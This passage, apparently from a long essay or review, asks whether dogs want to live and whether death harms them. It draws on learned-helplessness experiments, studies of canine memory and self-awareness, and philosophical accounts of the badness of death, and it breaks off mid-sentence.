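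A day later, the researchers put each dog in a box with two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. A dog could avoid the shock by jumping the barrier before it began, or end it by jumping afterwards. If a dog hadn't jumped within a minute of the lights dimming, the researchers stopped the trial and recorded its time as 60 seconds.

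| Group | Average time to jump | Average failures to escape in 10 trials | Dogs that failed 9 or 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 27.0 seconds | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | 48.2 seconds | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No earlier shocks | 25.9 seconds | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks escaped about as well as the dogs that had received none. Most of the yoked dogs endured shock after shock without escaping. Seven days later the researchers retested the six worst, and five of them failed to escape on every trial. Yoked dogs sometimes jumped and ended a shock, but then went back to enduring the shocks. An untreated dog that escaped once was likely to do so again.

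In the earlier illustration, a dog that wanted to live failed to flee 1% of the time and a merely frightened dog 2%. Seeing a dog stay put should therefore have lowered our estimate that it wanted to live from 50% to about 33%, a much bigger shift than fleeing produced. But those figures left out the dog's past. Whether Seligman and Maier's dogs stayed put depended largely on whether pressing a panel had stopped the shocks the day before. In a second experiment, nine dogs learned to jump the barrier before receiving 64 inescapable shocks, and afterwards they escaped about as well as dogs that had received no shocks in the harness. *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (Seligman, Maier and Geer, 1968) reports that helpless dogs improved when the experimenters repeatedly made them perform the response that ended the shock. Making a dog cross a barrier could easily show it that crossing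 worked, but it would be strange if this restored a will to live.

The researchers' explanation in 1967 was that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did affected the shock, and so had no incentive to act. Maier and Seligman reversed this in 2016. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, set out the revised view, on which passivity is what prolonged shock produces by default and what an animal learns is that it has control. Part of the reason is that the original account couldn't easily explain why the passivity usually wore off within two or three days. (The dogs that were still failing after a week had also gone through ten trials in the box itself.)

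Most of the evidence for the revision comes from male rats. One rat can stop shocks to its tail by turning a wheel, while another gets identical shocks that it can't stop. The inescapable shocks strongly activate cells in a part of the brainstem called the dorsal raphe nucleus. These cells release serotonin, a chemical messenger. Damage to this area blocks the later effects on behaviour, and activating the cells with a drug produces those effects in rats that have had no shocks. When a rat does have control, circuits in the prefrontal cortex detect this and reduce the activity of the serotonin cells.

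If, as in the drug result, a rat can become passive when nothing bad has happened to it, then passivity doesn't require the animal to have judged whether its life is worth continuing. Fruit flies can become passive too, though few people would call them despairing. *Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies* describes earlier work in which flies that couldn't control bursts of heat were later slower to escape and walked less.

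The passive animals also lose interest in things they used to enjoy, as depressed people often do, but that loss alone doesn't explain their passivity. Baratta and colleagues note that rats care less for sugar water and run less on a wheel after inescapable shocks, and that escapable shocks reduce both just as much. Yet rats that can control the shocks still escape well later. So an animal can go on escaping efficiently after losing much of this interest, and an owner could be wrong to take a sick dog's quickness to get out of the way as a sign that it still enjoys life.

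### Can an animal choose to die?

If some animals could decide to die, they would presumably also be able to prefer living. Peña-Guzmán (2017), in *Can nonhuman animals commit suicide?*, argues that self-destructive behaviour in humans and other animals lies on a continuum. The argument draws on evidence of negative emotions and mental disorders in animals, the nature of self-destructive behaviour, and the use of animals as models in suicide research. Such models would be of little use if animals were nothing like suicidal people.

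Peña-Guzmán answers the obvious objection that animals don't intend to die by arguing that people who kill themselves don't always intend to die either. *To Be, Or Not To Be*, a popular essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, gives impulsive suicides and the suicides of young people as examples. It also uses two cases from the sociologist Émile Durkheim: a soldier who runs at the enemy to save the regiment, and a mother who jumps in front of a truck to save her child.

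These cases are weaker than they look. Many people would say that the mother gave her life for her child, and would not call her death a suicide. In *Animal suicide*, a psychiatrist's reply, Preti (2018) likewise argues that animals that die defending their kin usually do not aim to die. Preti agrees that suicidal people often can't explain their reasons, but argues that an act is suicide only if the person at least knows or expects that it will kill them. Someone who steps out of a window believing they can fly, for example, has not committed suicide.

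If suicide requires no intention, only behaviour that injures or kills the animal, then animals certainly commit suicide, but this tells us nothing about whether they want to live. Mikhalevich objects that this definition groups together different kinds of behaviour. The exploding ant's behaviour is an adaptation, whereas the scorpion that supposedly stings itself to death may just be thrashing about, and many scorpions are immune to their own venom. Mikhalevich suggests relaxing the standard for intention so that it covers children, people with cognitive impairments and perhaps a few other species. This seems better, because it keeps intention, the part of suicide that would tell us something about an animal's attitude to its life.

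There is little field evidence that animals kill themselves. Preti reports that researchers who looked across thousands of species found nothing comparable to human suicide. The best-known examples are lemmings that die while dispersing and rodents that lose their fear of predators when infected with the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, but these are suicides only in a metaphorical sense. There is also a story of a dolphin that stopped breathing, which Preti dismisses as an anthropomorphic fable. This dismissal may be too quick, since captive dolphins can suffer badly, but a single story can't show that the dolphin knew it would die.

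Preti's most useful example is a deer that throws itself against the walls of its enclosure. Preti says it is trying to get out or to destroy something it perceives as a threat, though it looks as if it is trying to kill itself. The cow that jumped the fence also wanted to get out. The cow appears to be choosing life and the deer death, but a single motive would explain both, since the cow's fence was low enough to clear and the deer faced a solid wall. The German shepherd that fought its rescuer in the Los Angeles River falls somewhere between these two cases.

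Soper and Shackelford (2018) argue in *If nonhuman animals can suicide, why don't they?* that an animal able to escape pain by killing itself would often have reason to, and would then have no more offspring. They therefore think that selection is unlikely to have preserved this capacity in other animals, and that humans, who do have it, probably evolved defences against using it. Their argument suggests a further possibility, that creatures aware they can die may need something like a wish to live to keep them going when life hurts. An animal that has never thought of death as a way to escape pain doesn't need that protection, and fear of particular dangers may be enough for it. This is a conjecture, but it could explain why humans might have a preference for continued life that other animals lack, even though their fears are similar.

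Peña-Guzmán's critics don't all reject his starting point. In *Post-Darwin skepticism and run-of-the-mill suicide*, Hadley (2018) allows that animals may be self-conscious but denies that a continuum of self-destructive behaviour shows that they can intentionally kill themselves. In *Self, death, and suicide*, Ristau (2017) thinks Peña-Guzmán makes a strong case that many captive animals suffer severely, but doubts the evidence that they understand death. Peña-Guzmán (2018) responds to the commentaries in *Can nondolphins commit suicide?*, where he warns against accusing people of anthropomorphism too readily. He is right that the accusation settles nothing by itself, but his critics' main point is that the behaviour has other explanations, which doesn't require assuming that animals are simple.

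Baum (2018), in *What is suicide?*, would set aside the question of intent. Coroners often can't tell whether a person who drowned or overdosed meant to die, and it must be harder to tell with a dolphin. Baum proposes studying self-injury in general, in humans and animals, and looking for causes people can do something about, such as isolation, idleness, pain and loss. Mikhalevich adds that an animal that keeps injuring itself is probably suffering greatly, and that its suffering is what matters morally. A kennelled dog that chews its leg raw needs a vet, company and something to do, whether or not it wants to die.

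## Can a dog think about its own future or about death?

Fear and hunger can explain nearly everything a dog does to stay alive. If a dog also wants to live, that wish must presumably be about its own future or the prospect of dying, so it matters whether dogs can think about either.

### What the wish would have to contain

Michael Tooley gave the best-known argument on this point in *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972). Tooley asked which beings have a right to life, and held that a being can have a right to something only if it is able to want it. On this account, to want to go on living is to want this statement to be true: "I, the subject having these experiences now, will still be having experiences later." Nobody can want a statement to be true without understanding it, and understanding this one requires the concept of a self that continues through time. A being without that concept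 therefore can't want to go on living. Tooley concluded that newborn babies have no serious right to life, and worried that some adult animals might have one.

The doubtful step is the claim that wanting always involves understanding a statement. A newborn puppy wants milk, but it surely doesn't understand any statement about milk. We can call its felt desire a desire for milk because the puppy searches for milk and stops when it finds it.

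It is much harder to see what would make something a desire for continued life. A dog never encounters being alive as a separate thing, the way it encounters milk. So even if Tooley's requirement is too strict for simple wants, a dog would still seem to need some way of representing its own future to want to go on living, though perhaps a much cruder one than Tooley had in mind. It might be enough for the dog to have a sense of its own body and to expect that same body to exist later.

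### The dog at the wrong tree

Some philosophers doubt that a dog's beliefs and wants have any definite content. The usual example comes from Norman Malcolm's lecture *Thoughtless Brutes*, from the early 1970s. A dog chases a cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog misses the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm was willing to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, but denied that this thought had passed through the dog's mind.

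Donald Davidson went further in *Rational Animals* (1982). If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree? There seems to be no right answer. Davidson added that believing anything about a tree requires many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water, and that nothing a dog does shows that it has these beliefs.

A wish to live would be even harder to identify. A dog struggling in a river might want to go on living, to breathe, to get back to its family, or just for the struggle to stop.

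One reply is that the problem lies in our vocabulary rather than in the dog's ability to think. When we say "tree", we bring in everything we know about trees. A dog may instead group things by whether cats can climb them or whether it would urinate on them, and we have no word for its category. Small children also know very little about trees, yet we readily say that a two-year-old thinks the cat is up a tree.

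Comstock (2019), in *Nonhuman Self-Investment Value*, takes another reply from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who treats a concept as a way of keeping track of the same thing through its different appearances. On this view, a dog who can recognise her pup by sight, smell or bark has a concept of that pup, whether or not she shares it with anyone.

Davidson also held that a creature can't have beliefs unless it grasps that beliefs can be false, which he thought required language. Comstock answers with an experiment by Juliane Bräuer and Julia Belger on 48 dogs. The researchers dragged one of two toys across the floor to leave a trail, then put the other toy at the end of it. Many dogs hesitated on reaching it or carried on searching. Comstock infers that dogs know when they have a false belief. That goes too far, because a dog can notice that the toy is the wrong one without thinking about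 its own belief. But the dogs do seem to have expected a particular toy, and that expectation is specific enough for them to have wanted it.

A dog can track a toy by its smell and so have wants about that toy, but it is less clear how a dog would track its own continued existence.

### What dogs remember

People can relive a particular afternoon in memory and imagine one that hasn't happened yet. Psychologists call this mental time travel, and they call the remembering part episodic memory. Several philosophers, including Peter Singer, base their conclusions about killing animals partly on the extent to which animals can do this.

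Remembering an event is different from knowing a fact learned from it. In *Episodic memory in animals?*, Zentall (2025) gives the example of one student who knows that last night's dinner was pizza because it is always pizza on Mondays, and another who recalls the meal itself. To test an animal for the second kind of memory, researchers ask it an unexpected question about something it had no reason to note.

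In 2016, Claudia Fugazza's group in Budapest tried this with dogs that they had trained to copy a person's actions on command. They then taught the dogs to lie down after every demonstration, so that they would stop expecting to copy it. The dogs could still copy the action when the command came unexpectedly, both a minute and an hour after the demonstration. Critics pointed out that in the dogs' earlier training a demonstration had always led to a test, so they may have been memorising the actions anyway.

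Fugazza, Pongrácz and colleagues (2020), in *Mental representation and episodic-like memory of own actions in dogs*, got round this by testing dogs' memory of their own actions. They first taught ten dogs to repeat their last action on the command "Repeat!". Later, the owner sat on a sofa or bench and ignored the dog until it did something recognisable, such as drinking from its bowl or jumping on the sofa. The owner then gave the command, either at once or after the dog had spent some time in a crate. In a second version, the dog had new objects to explore.

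| Delay before "Repeat!" | Dogs that repeated an everyday action | Dogs that repeated an action with a new object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 20 seconds | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 1 minute | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 1 hour | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

When the owners brought the dogs back to the same place and either gave no command or said a meaningless word, no dog repeated the action. So the dogs weren't just doing what they always do there.

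The success rate falls with time and is low after an hour. Fugazza and colleagues think this resembles the way episodic memories fade. *Transitional gradation and the distinction between episodic and semantic memory* (2024) suggests that the command may instead become more ambiguous as time passes. After an hour, a dog may remember jumping on the sofa but not realise that this is what it should repeat. The place also seems to matter, since none of the four dogs that heard the command somewhere else repeated their action.

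Even on the generous reading, the results show only that the dogs remembered what they had done. Fugazza and colleagues say their results don't establish that the dogs were aware of themselves as the ones who did it, and this awareness is what comes closest to Tooley's continuing self.

Reviewers disagree about how much such results show. Zentall counts dogs, along with pigeons, rats, dolphins and tits, among the animals that have passed an unexpected-question test, and thinks that one function of such memories is to help an animal prepare for the future. The 2026 conference talk *Animals, mental time travel and the harm of death* is more sceptical, arguing that nobody can confidently say of any other species whether it has mental time travel. Citing Boyle and Brown's 2025 review, *Episodic memory in animals*, among other work, it adds that if animals have this ability, it probably varies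 between species. A dog's version might help it find a buried bone without giving it wishes about next year.

### Which dog is which

Dogs take little notice of themselves in mirrors, whereas most chimpanzees will use a mirror to inspect a mark secretly put on their brow. Because dogs rely more on their noses, Horowitz gave 36 of them a smell-based version of this test in *Smelling themselves* (2017). Each dog could sniff canisters containing its own urine, its own urine with a piece of diseased tissue added, or another dog's urine. The dogs sniffed their own urine for longer when it had been altered, and sniffed other dogs' urine for longer than their own.

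The diseased tissue may have been interesting in itself. Scientific American's *do dogs know themselves* describes a second experiment, in which Horowitz used anise oil with 12 dogs. They sniffed the mixture of their own urine and the oil for longer than either one alone.

This makes it unlikely that the added smell was the only attraction, but it doesn't show that the dogs recognised the urine as their own. Fugazza and colleagues point out that a dog may be surprised by any change to a very familiar smell. It might well react the same way to its owner's coat if someone had spilled perfume on it. Gordon Gallup, who devised the mirror test, and James Anderson objected in 2018 that a dog that recognised the altered smell as its own should then have sniffed itself, and that Horowitz reported no such behaviour. Cazzolla Gatti replies in *How neglecting original scientific research and claiming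 for (re)discovering brings us back* that dogs in an earlier study did do this. Cazzolla Gatti ran that study and is complaining that Horowitz didn't cite it, so an independent repetition would help.

There is better evidence that dogs take account of their own bodies. Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle*, asked 32 dogs to stand on a small mat, pick up a toy and hand it to their owner. In the main test, the researchers fastened the toy to the mat, so a dog couldn't lift it without stepping off. In the control, they fastened it to the ground. On the first attempt, 27 dogs left the mat in the main test and 14 in the control. The dogs weren't just reacting to the mat moving under their feet, since only 5 of 49 stepped off when an experimenter tugged at the mat.

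A dog might also step off the mat by accident while backing away with the toy in its mouth, which was easier when the toy wasn't fixed to the ground. To check for this, Lenkei and colleagues timed how soon the dogs' hind feet left the mat. Over four attempts, the hind feet came off sooner in the main test. On the first attempt alone there was no significant difference, so some dogs may have learned what to do as they went along.

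For a dog, knowing that it is standing on the mat is very different from knowing that it will exist tomorrow. Hermit crabs choose shells that fit them and snakes choose gaps they can get through, according to *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas* (2025), but few people think a hermit crab has any idea of its own future.

A self, on Tooley's account, has experiences and other mental states, so it would be more telling if dogs knew something about their own minds. In one experiment that Comstock describes, dogs had to find a toy behind one of two barriers, each with a gap they could look through. Dogs that had seen where the toy went mostly walked straight to it, while dogs that hadn't often looked through the gaps first. This might suggest they knew they didn't know where it was. In two earlier studies, however, dogs in a similar position chose without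 checking. Comstock also gives a simpler explanation for the looking. A dog that half expects the toy behind each barrier has no strong reason to go to either, so it looks around.

### A minimal concept of death

Wanting not to die seems to require some idea of dying. Most philosophers who write about killing animals have assumed that animals have no such idea. Monsó (2019), in *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death*, argues that these philosophers have set the standard too high. Psychologists who study children break the adult concept into seven parts: the dead no longer do anything, they can't come back, all living things die, I will die too, death can't be avoided for ever, it happens because the body breaks down, and nobody can tell exactly when it will happen. Children take about ten years to learn all seven, but nobody says that a six-year-old has no idea of death.

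Monsó keeps only the first two parts and adds an expectation. An animal has a minimal concept of death if it can recognise some dead individuals, with some reliability, as beings that

- it would expect to do the things living beings do,
- don't do them, and
- can't start doing them again.

A dog that has lived with a bad-tempered old cat might nose the cat's dead body, expecting a hiss, and get none. If the dog keeps coming back to try again, it may be treating the cat as asleep. If it gives up for good, and never does so with a sleeping cat, it may have understood that the cat will not hiss again.

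An animal can tell the dead from the living without understanding death. Ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest because they react to oleic acid, which dead ants give off. If researchers put oleic acid on a live ant, the others carry it out too, however much it moves. An ant can't learn from this mistake, because it wasn't trying to judge whether its nestmate was dead. Similarly, rats bury anaesthetised rats, and even pieces of wood, that smell of decay.

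The best evidence that an animal understands death would be behaviour that is varied and changes with experience. Monsó lists chimpanzees that hit or shake a corpse, perhaps to see whether it responds, and monkeys that carry a dead infant in ways they would never carry a live one. Animals that have encountered death before might abandon a body sooner. Each of these behaviours has other explanations, so none is conclusive alone, but a species that showed most of them would be a good candidate for understanding death.

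Monsó also suggests an experiment that requires no corpses. An animal would learn to get a reward from a device, perhaps a touch screen for dogs, and the device would then break in a clearly permanent way. An animal that understood this would look for another way to get the reward. But a dog may also abandon a broken screen just because pressing it has stopped producing food, so it would have to give up after seeing the screen break and before pressing it again.

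Monsó told Big Brains, a University of Chicago podcast, that many city dogs probably know little about death because they so rarely encounter it. Dogs that live by hunting and scavenging have far more chances to learn about it.

### Its own death

Monsó leaves one's own mortality out of the minimal concept of death because a creature can understand that another has died without understanding that it can die too. If you learned that some people, including you, would never die, you would still understand what had happened when you heard that your neighbour had died. A dog could therefore have the minimal concept without ever suspecting that it could die.

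Monsó thinks an animal that has seen several others die from the same cause might generalise and conclude, when it encounters that cause, that its own life is at risk. She doubts an animal could work out that its death is inevitable, since people know this largely because other people have told them.

It would be hard to show that an animal had drawn even the more modest conclusion. Crows avoid feeding where they have found a dead crow, but a crow can learn that a place is dangerous without thinking that it could die there. Suppose a dog watched one dog eat from a red bowl and sleep for an hour, and another eat from a blue bowl and die just as quietly. If the watching dog then ate from the red bowl and refused the blue one, that would be some evidence that it saw death as something that could happen to it, and as worse than sleep. The experiment would be unethical, and it still wouldn't be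 conclusive, because the dog might avoid the blue bowl only because it associated the bowl with a cold, strange-smelling body.

### When a companion dog dies

Many owners are sure that their dog understood when another dog in the house died. Stefania Uccheddu and colleagues (2022), in *Domestic dogs (Canis familiaris) grieve over the loss of a conspecific*, surveyed 426 Italian owners who had lost one dog while they still had another. Of these, 86% had noticed changes for the worse in the surviving dog. It wanted more attention in 67% of cases, played less in 57%, was less active in 46% and ate less in about a third. In about a quarter of cases, the changes lasted more than six months. The changes were more marked if the two dogs had been friendly, but how long the dogs had lived together made no difference.

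All of this comes from owners' memories, and the owners were grieving too. Owners who reported more grief and anger of their own also reported bigger changes in their dogs. Grief may have led them to see sadness in a dog that was just lying down, or a miserable household may have upset the dog. The survey also had no comparison group, such as dogs whose companion had moved to another home.

Even accurate reports of dogs grieving may not show that dogs understand death. Monsó points out that people grieve when someone they love moves to another country, and can read of a stranger's death without grieving. A dog that stops eating after its companion dies may miss that dog badly and have no idea that it is dead. If a dog reacted the same way when a companion was rehomed, the reaction would be good evidence of attachment but not of a concept of death.

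### Wanting something later

Comstock makes the most ambitious case that dogs think about their futures. It began as a question about the damages owed when someone wrongfully kills a dog. Courts in the United States have traditionally awarded the owner the dog's market value, which is often nothing. More recently, some have included the dog's value to its owner, and a jury in Washington State awarded $100,000 to a man whose neighbour had shot his dog Chucky. Comstock argues that courts should also count the dog's value to itself, because a dog invests in itself by making an effort now for a benefit it expects to enjoy later, as when it buries a bone or learns the rules of the house.

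Comstock compares a dog's thinking about the future to that of a three-year-old who leaves one marshmallow uneaten to get a second. On this view, Chucky needs only a desire to play with his peanut-butter toy, a belief about how to get to it, and enough self-control to follow the plan. Comstock doesn't claim that dogs picture themselves next summer or have a story of their own lives.

Dogs have some self-control. They can learn not to touch a target when a person signals "stop", even when they also hear a whistle that means "go". They can also wait for a better reward, though usually not for long. Désirée Brucks and colleagues tested 16 dogs in a 2017 study, *Reward type and behavioural patterns predict dogs' success in a delay of gratification paradigm*. Most waited no more than ten seconds, some up to 140 seconds, and one for 15 minutes.

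These times are a problem for Comstock because he defines the medium-term future as starting at dozens of minutes. A dog that waits ten seconds with the food in view needs restraint more than foresight. Comstock's best example of a longer wait is a wolf hunt that the biologist David Mech watched in July 2006. Two wolves discovered a herd of muskoxen at about 2:30 in the afternoon. That evening they moved near a meadow, lay out of sight for about three hours, and charged at around midnight, when the herd had come their way. Mech took this as a sign of foresight and planning. He may be right, but wolves that had learned where muskoxen like to graze could have done the same with much less foresight, and this was a single hunt.

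A stronger sign of foresight would be an animal providing for a need it doesn't have yet. Zentall describes scrub jays that learned they would get peanuts for breakfast if they woke in one compartment and kibble if they woke in another. When they could store food the evening before, in each compartment they stored more of the food they didn't expect to get there. A similar result in dogs would be more persuasive than bone-burying, which may be pure instinct.

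But a jay that stores food for breakfast need not wish to be alive at breakfast, because an animal can want something without wanting everything it depends on. When a dog lies by the door at five o'clock, wanting its owner to come home at six, it has no wish about the trains its owner needs to get home. The dog must also be alive at six to greet its owner, but it needn't have a wish about that either.

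People usually connect looking forward to something with needing to be alive for it. A woman who is looking forward to her daughter's wedding and gets a frightening diagnosis will want to live until the wedding, because she knows she may die and miss it. To make the same connection, the dog by the door would have to understand that it might be dead by six. That requires having Monsó's concept of death and also applying it to itself.

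Comstock discusses the objection that a dog growling at an enemy is trying to survive, not thinking that it would be desirable to go on existing. The reply is that dogs can value their bodies and the rewards ahead of them without thinking of themselves as minds. If that is right, dogs have wants about the future, but it doesn't follow that they want to go on existing. *Animals, mental time travel and the harm of death* supports the first point, since people too can have wants about the future without mentally travelling there, and it calls the evidence that animals have such wants sparse but suggestive. If dogs do have such wants, a dog that dies before one is satisfied loses something it wanted, whether or not it ever wanted to live. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to make its death bad for it.

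## Does death harm a dog that has no desire to live?

Suppose a healthy seven-year-old dog dies under anaesthetic during routine dental work. It felt no pain or fear, and it had never thought about its own future. If it had survived, it would have had about six more good years. Its owners would probably say that the dog has lost a great deal, as they have. Some philosophers disagree, because they think death can't be a misfortune for an animal that has nothing it wants to live for.

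### The life it would have had

The simplest case for the owners' view is an argument that Bradley makes about cows, and it works just as well for dogs:

1. Death is bad for a person or an animal exactly when it leaves them with a lower lifetime welfare than they would otherwise have had.
2. Death sometimes leaves a cow with a lower lifetime welfare than it would otherwise have had.
3. So death is sometimes bad for a cow.

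The first premise is the deprivation account, the view that death is bad for an individual when it makes that individual's life as a whole go worse than it otherwise would have. The second premise needs very little support, because pleasure is good for a cow, pain is bad for it, and some of the cows that die would have had more pleasure than pain if they had lived. Neither premise refers to a wish to live. On this account, an early death can also be good for a dog whose remaining weeks would be mostly pain.

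Epicurus objected that the dead no longer exist, so death has nobody to harm. If so, death doesn't harm people either, and Bradley sets the objection aside because the question here is whether animals differ from people. *Utilitarianism and the Harm of Killing*, by Peter Carruthers, gives an example of harm from a loss that the victim, like the dog, never notices. A crooked lawyer cheats an heir out of millions before the heir learns that a rich uncle left them the money. The lawyer has clearly harmed the heir by preventing everything they would have enjoyed. The heir is still alive, so this doesn't answer Epicurus. Despite his doubts about animal consciousness, Carruthers concludes there that, for a utilitarian, death harms an animal in just the way it harms a person.

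Harman (2011), in *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death*, argues that anyone who believes we need a good reason to cause a dog intense pain should believe that we also need one to kill it painlessly. One objection is that a dog killed painlessly only misses out on a benefit, such as six more good years, and failing to get a benefit isn't usually a harm. Harman agrees that if you write an acquaintance a cheque for $200 on a whim and then tear it up, you don't need to justify yourself. But deafening someone also only takes away a benefit, and it plainly harms them. In Harman's view, the difference is that physically interfering with someone so that they lose a benefit typically harms them, and killing a dog is an interference of this kind.

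### Desires that give a reason to live

The main alternative to the deprivation account comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who distinguished two kinds of desire in a 1973 paper. *The Badness of Death for Sociable Cattle* (Story, 2023) illustrates the difference with wanting to have a cavity filled and wanting to visit space. If you learned that you would die tomorrow, you would stop caring about the filling, because you wanted it only on the assumption that you would be alive, but you would still be disappointed about not visiting space. The desire to visit space is categorical, meaning that it isn't conditional on being alive and so can give you a reason to go on living.

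Ruth Cigman and Christopher Belshaw hold that death is a misfortune only for those who can have categorical desires, and that animals, or most of them, can't. Cigman's requirement is very demanding, because to have such a desire one must either understand that death closes off a possible future for ever, or have grasped that idea and rejected it in favour of immortality. Belshaw's version is easier to accept. In a passage quoted in *Categorical Desires and the Badness of Animal Death* (2017), Belshaw allows that a dog may want its master to come home and take it for a walk, but denies that this can give the dog a reason to go on living.

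A bedridden woman who is tired of life might want only her painkillers. She would want them if she were going to be alive, but they would give her no reason to stay alive, and dying would plausibly be no loss to her. Belshaw would say the dog at the vet's was in much the same position, even though it was happy.

Bradley doubts that animals' desires are conditional on their staying alive. Suppose a cow sees some grass and sets off to eat it, but a cannonball kills the cow instantly. It seems wrong to say that the cow wanted the grass only on condition that it would be alive, because it just wanted the grass. Conditional desires are, if anything, more sophisticated than unconditional ones. Story similarly argues that it is inconsistent to say that cattle's desires are conditional on their own survival while denying that they understand themselves as lasting through time.

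Belshaw could answer that a desire can fail to give a reason for living even if it contains no thought about being alive. A sausage on the far pavement gives a dog a reason to cross the road, but the dog can't see it as a reason to stay alive. That seems right, but a future good might still give an animal a reason to live that the animal can't recognise. Bradley's example of the toddler, who has no idea what death is, suggests that it can.

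Suppose, though, that all of a dog's desires are conditional on its being alive. When a condition fails, Bradley explains, the desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated. Death cancels it, as if it had never existed. If a satisfied desire is worth +1 to the dog, a frustrated one −1 and a cancelled one 0, then a dog that dies before a walk it would have enjoyed gets 0 instead of +1. Death therefore leaves it worse off, even on a theory that counts only desires. The bedridden woman is different because she wants the painkillers only to be free of pain, which dying also achieves, whereas the dog wants the walk for its own sake.

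The requirement also gives the wrong answer for some people. Harman describes a woman too depressed to have any desires about her future, whose family is about to get her treatment that will work. Dying now would frustrate none of her plans, but it would deprive her of a good life. Harman also imagines someone who enjoys life but has no plans or expectations. If her death would be bad for her, it is hard to see why the dog's wouldn't be. Bradley points out a further oddity in Cigman's version. People who meet it disagree about whether death is the end, so at least some of them meet it by holding a false belief about death. It seems odd that anyone would need a false belief for their death to be bad for them.

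In *Categorical Desires and the Badness of Animal Death*, Bower and Fischer also doubt that categorical desires matter here, but they expect arguments like these to end in a standoff, because Belshaw can always add a qualification or accept an awkward result. He could say, for instance, that death isn't bad for infants, though few people would agree.

### Regan and Simmons on an interest in living

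Tom Regan, who defends animal rights, argues that death harms an animal by depriving it, even if the animal doesn't feel or understand the loss. He considers death the greatest harm of this kind because it takes away every opportunity for satisfaction. But he doesn't think it harms everyone equally. In his example, four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that will sink unless one of them goes overboard. Regan would sacrifice the dog because any of the people would lose more by dying, and he would sacrifice a million dogs to save the four people for the same reason.

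Aaron Simmons questions whether an animal's interest in life rests on its future opportunities, because it isn't clear that those opportunities belong to the same continuing self, or why they should have value for an animal that can't think about them. He bases this interest on what the animal already enjoys. A dog that loves its walks enjoys each one, but it also has a standing desire for them that lasts between walks, just as someone who loves music still loves it while washing up. Death thwarts that desire, so the dog has an interest in living even if it has never wanted to live.

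Simmons's view has an advantage over theories that count only the desires an animal has at the time. Carruthers points out that, if only those desires matter, we may have to feed a hungry dog, but killing it once it had eaten and fallen asleep would frustrate no desire. On Simmons's view, the sleeping dog still loves its walks, and so did the dog under the anaesthetic. The view has more trouble with a newborn puppy, which has hardly had time to come to love anything. The deprivation account avoids this problem because the puppy has a whole life to lose.

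It is also disputable whether a thwarted desire is a harm when nobody ever feels it. Peter Singer holds that creatures that understand they exist over time have more to lose by dying, because they can have preferences about their futures. Carruthers tests whether an unfelt disappointment can be a harm by imagining Astrid, an astronaut who leaves Earth for ever with no radio. She badly wants the statue of her late husband to outlast her, but lightning destroys it within months. Carruthers thinks this does her no harm, because she can never know. If he is right, even a person's death is bad only because it prevents future satisfaction, and a dog can lose that too. But many people will feel that something has gone wrong for Astrid, and they have more reason to think that people lose something in death that dogs don't.

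### Good moments without a good life

David Velleman accepts that a cow can have good and bad moments, but denies that these add up to a lifetime welfare. This would undermine the second premise of Bradley's argument, since death can't lower a lifetime welfare that a cow doesn't have.

Velleman thinks it is better to work through the troubles in a marriage and live happily afterwards than to divorce and be equally happy with someone new, even if every moment would be just as pleasant either way, because in the first case the earlier effort leads to the later happiness. So he thinks the value of a life depends partly on how its events are connected, not only on how good each moment is. He adds that nothing can be good or bad in itself for a creature that can't care about it. A cow can care how things are now, but he assumes it can't care how its life goes as a whole. He concludes that a longer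 life is no better for it than a shorter one.

Suppose a cow has two possible futures. In one, people torture it constantly until it dies, and in the other it is happy and free. Velleman's view implies that the second future has better moments but isn't better for the cow. Bradley says this cannot be right.

Velleman might explain our preference without adding moments up, by saying that the happy cow is better off at each moment. That explanation doesn't work for a dog that will be in agony whatever we do, when we can either end its life after an hour or leave it to suffer for a year. Each moment is equally bad, so if a dog's bad moments don't add up, the year is no worse for it than the hour, and putting it to sleep does it no good. Anyone who thinks a quick death can be a mercy must therefore accept that bad moments add up, and then good ones must add up too.

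Bradley offers a way to keep part of Velleman's idea. A school class can be happy because each child in it is happy, though a class can't care about anything. In the same way, a cow's life can be good because its moments are good, even if the cow doesn't care about its life. Perhaps only those who can contemplate their lives can benefit from having a good story, such as one of redemption. Browning and Veit (2020) think animals can benefit in this way too, because the order of good and bad events also matters in their lives. If they are right, it is worse for a dog to go from a loving home to a bare cage than from the cage to the home, even if it spends the same number of years in each.

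Belshaw suggests a more radical picture, in which an animal's life is a series of short, separate lives. Killing a dog would then be more like preventing later dogs from existing than like cutting a life short. Harman tests a view of this kind with a young cat that will die within days, hardly suffering, unless it has surgery. The operation will cause serious pain for a few days and discomfort for a month, but afterwards the cat can expect a long, happy life. Most people think a vet may operate. But if the cat were a series of separate beings, the vet would be hurting one of them so that others could exist and be happy, which we don't normally allow. Harman notes that if we defend the surgery by saying it is fine to hurt one animal to benefit another, we are left with only weak reasons not to make animals suffer.

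Another reason to doubt the picture of separate lives, according to Story, is that a cow wakes to a calf she knows, looks out for the companions she grazes with, and knows what to do when the dominant cow swings her head. Dogs wake to a familiar household in much the same way.

### How large is the loss?

On the deprivation account, the worst time to die is immediately after one begins to exist, because that is when one has the most life to lose. Jeff McMahan finds this hard to believe. If a human being begins to exist at conception, the account implies that the death of a fertilised egg is a worse misfortune than the death of a twenty-year-old.

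McMahan (2015) argues in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death* that the misfortune of death depends on how much good life an individual loses and how closely its mind at the time of death would have been connected to its later self, through such things as memories, desires and intentions. This is the time-relative interest account. Fuller (2022) explains in *How bad, if at all, is death for nonhuman animals?* that it draws on Derek Parfit's argument that connections like these, rather than simply being the same individual, give us a special reason to care about our own futures.

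McMahan doesn't say how much weight each factor should have. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

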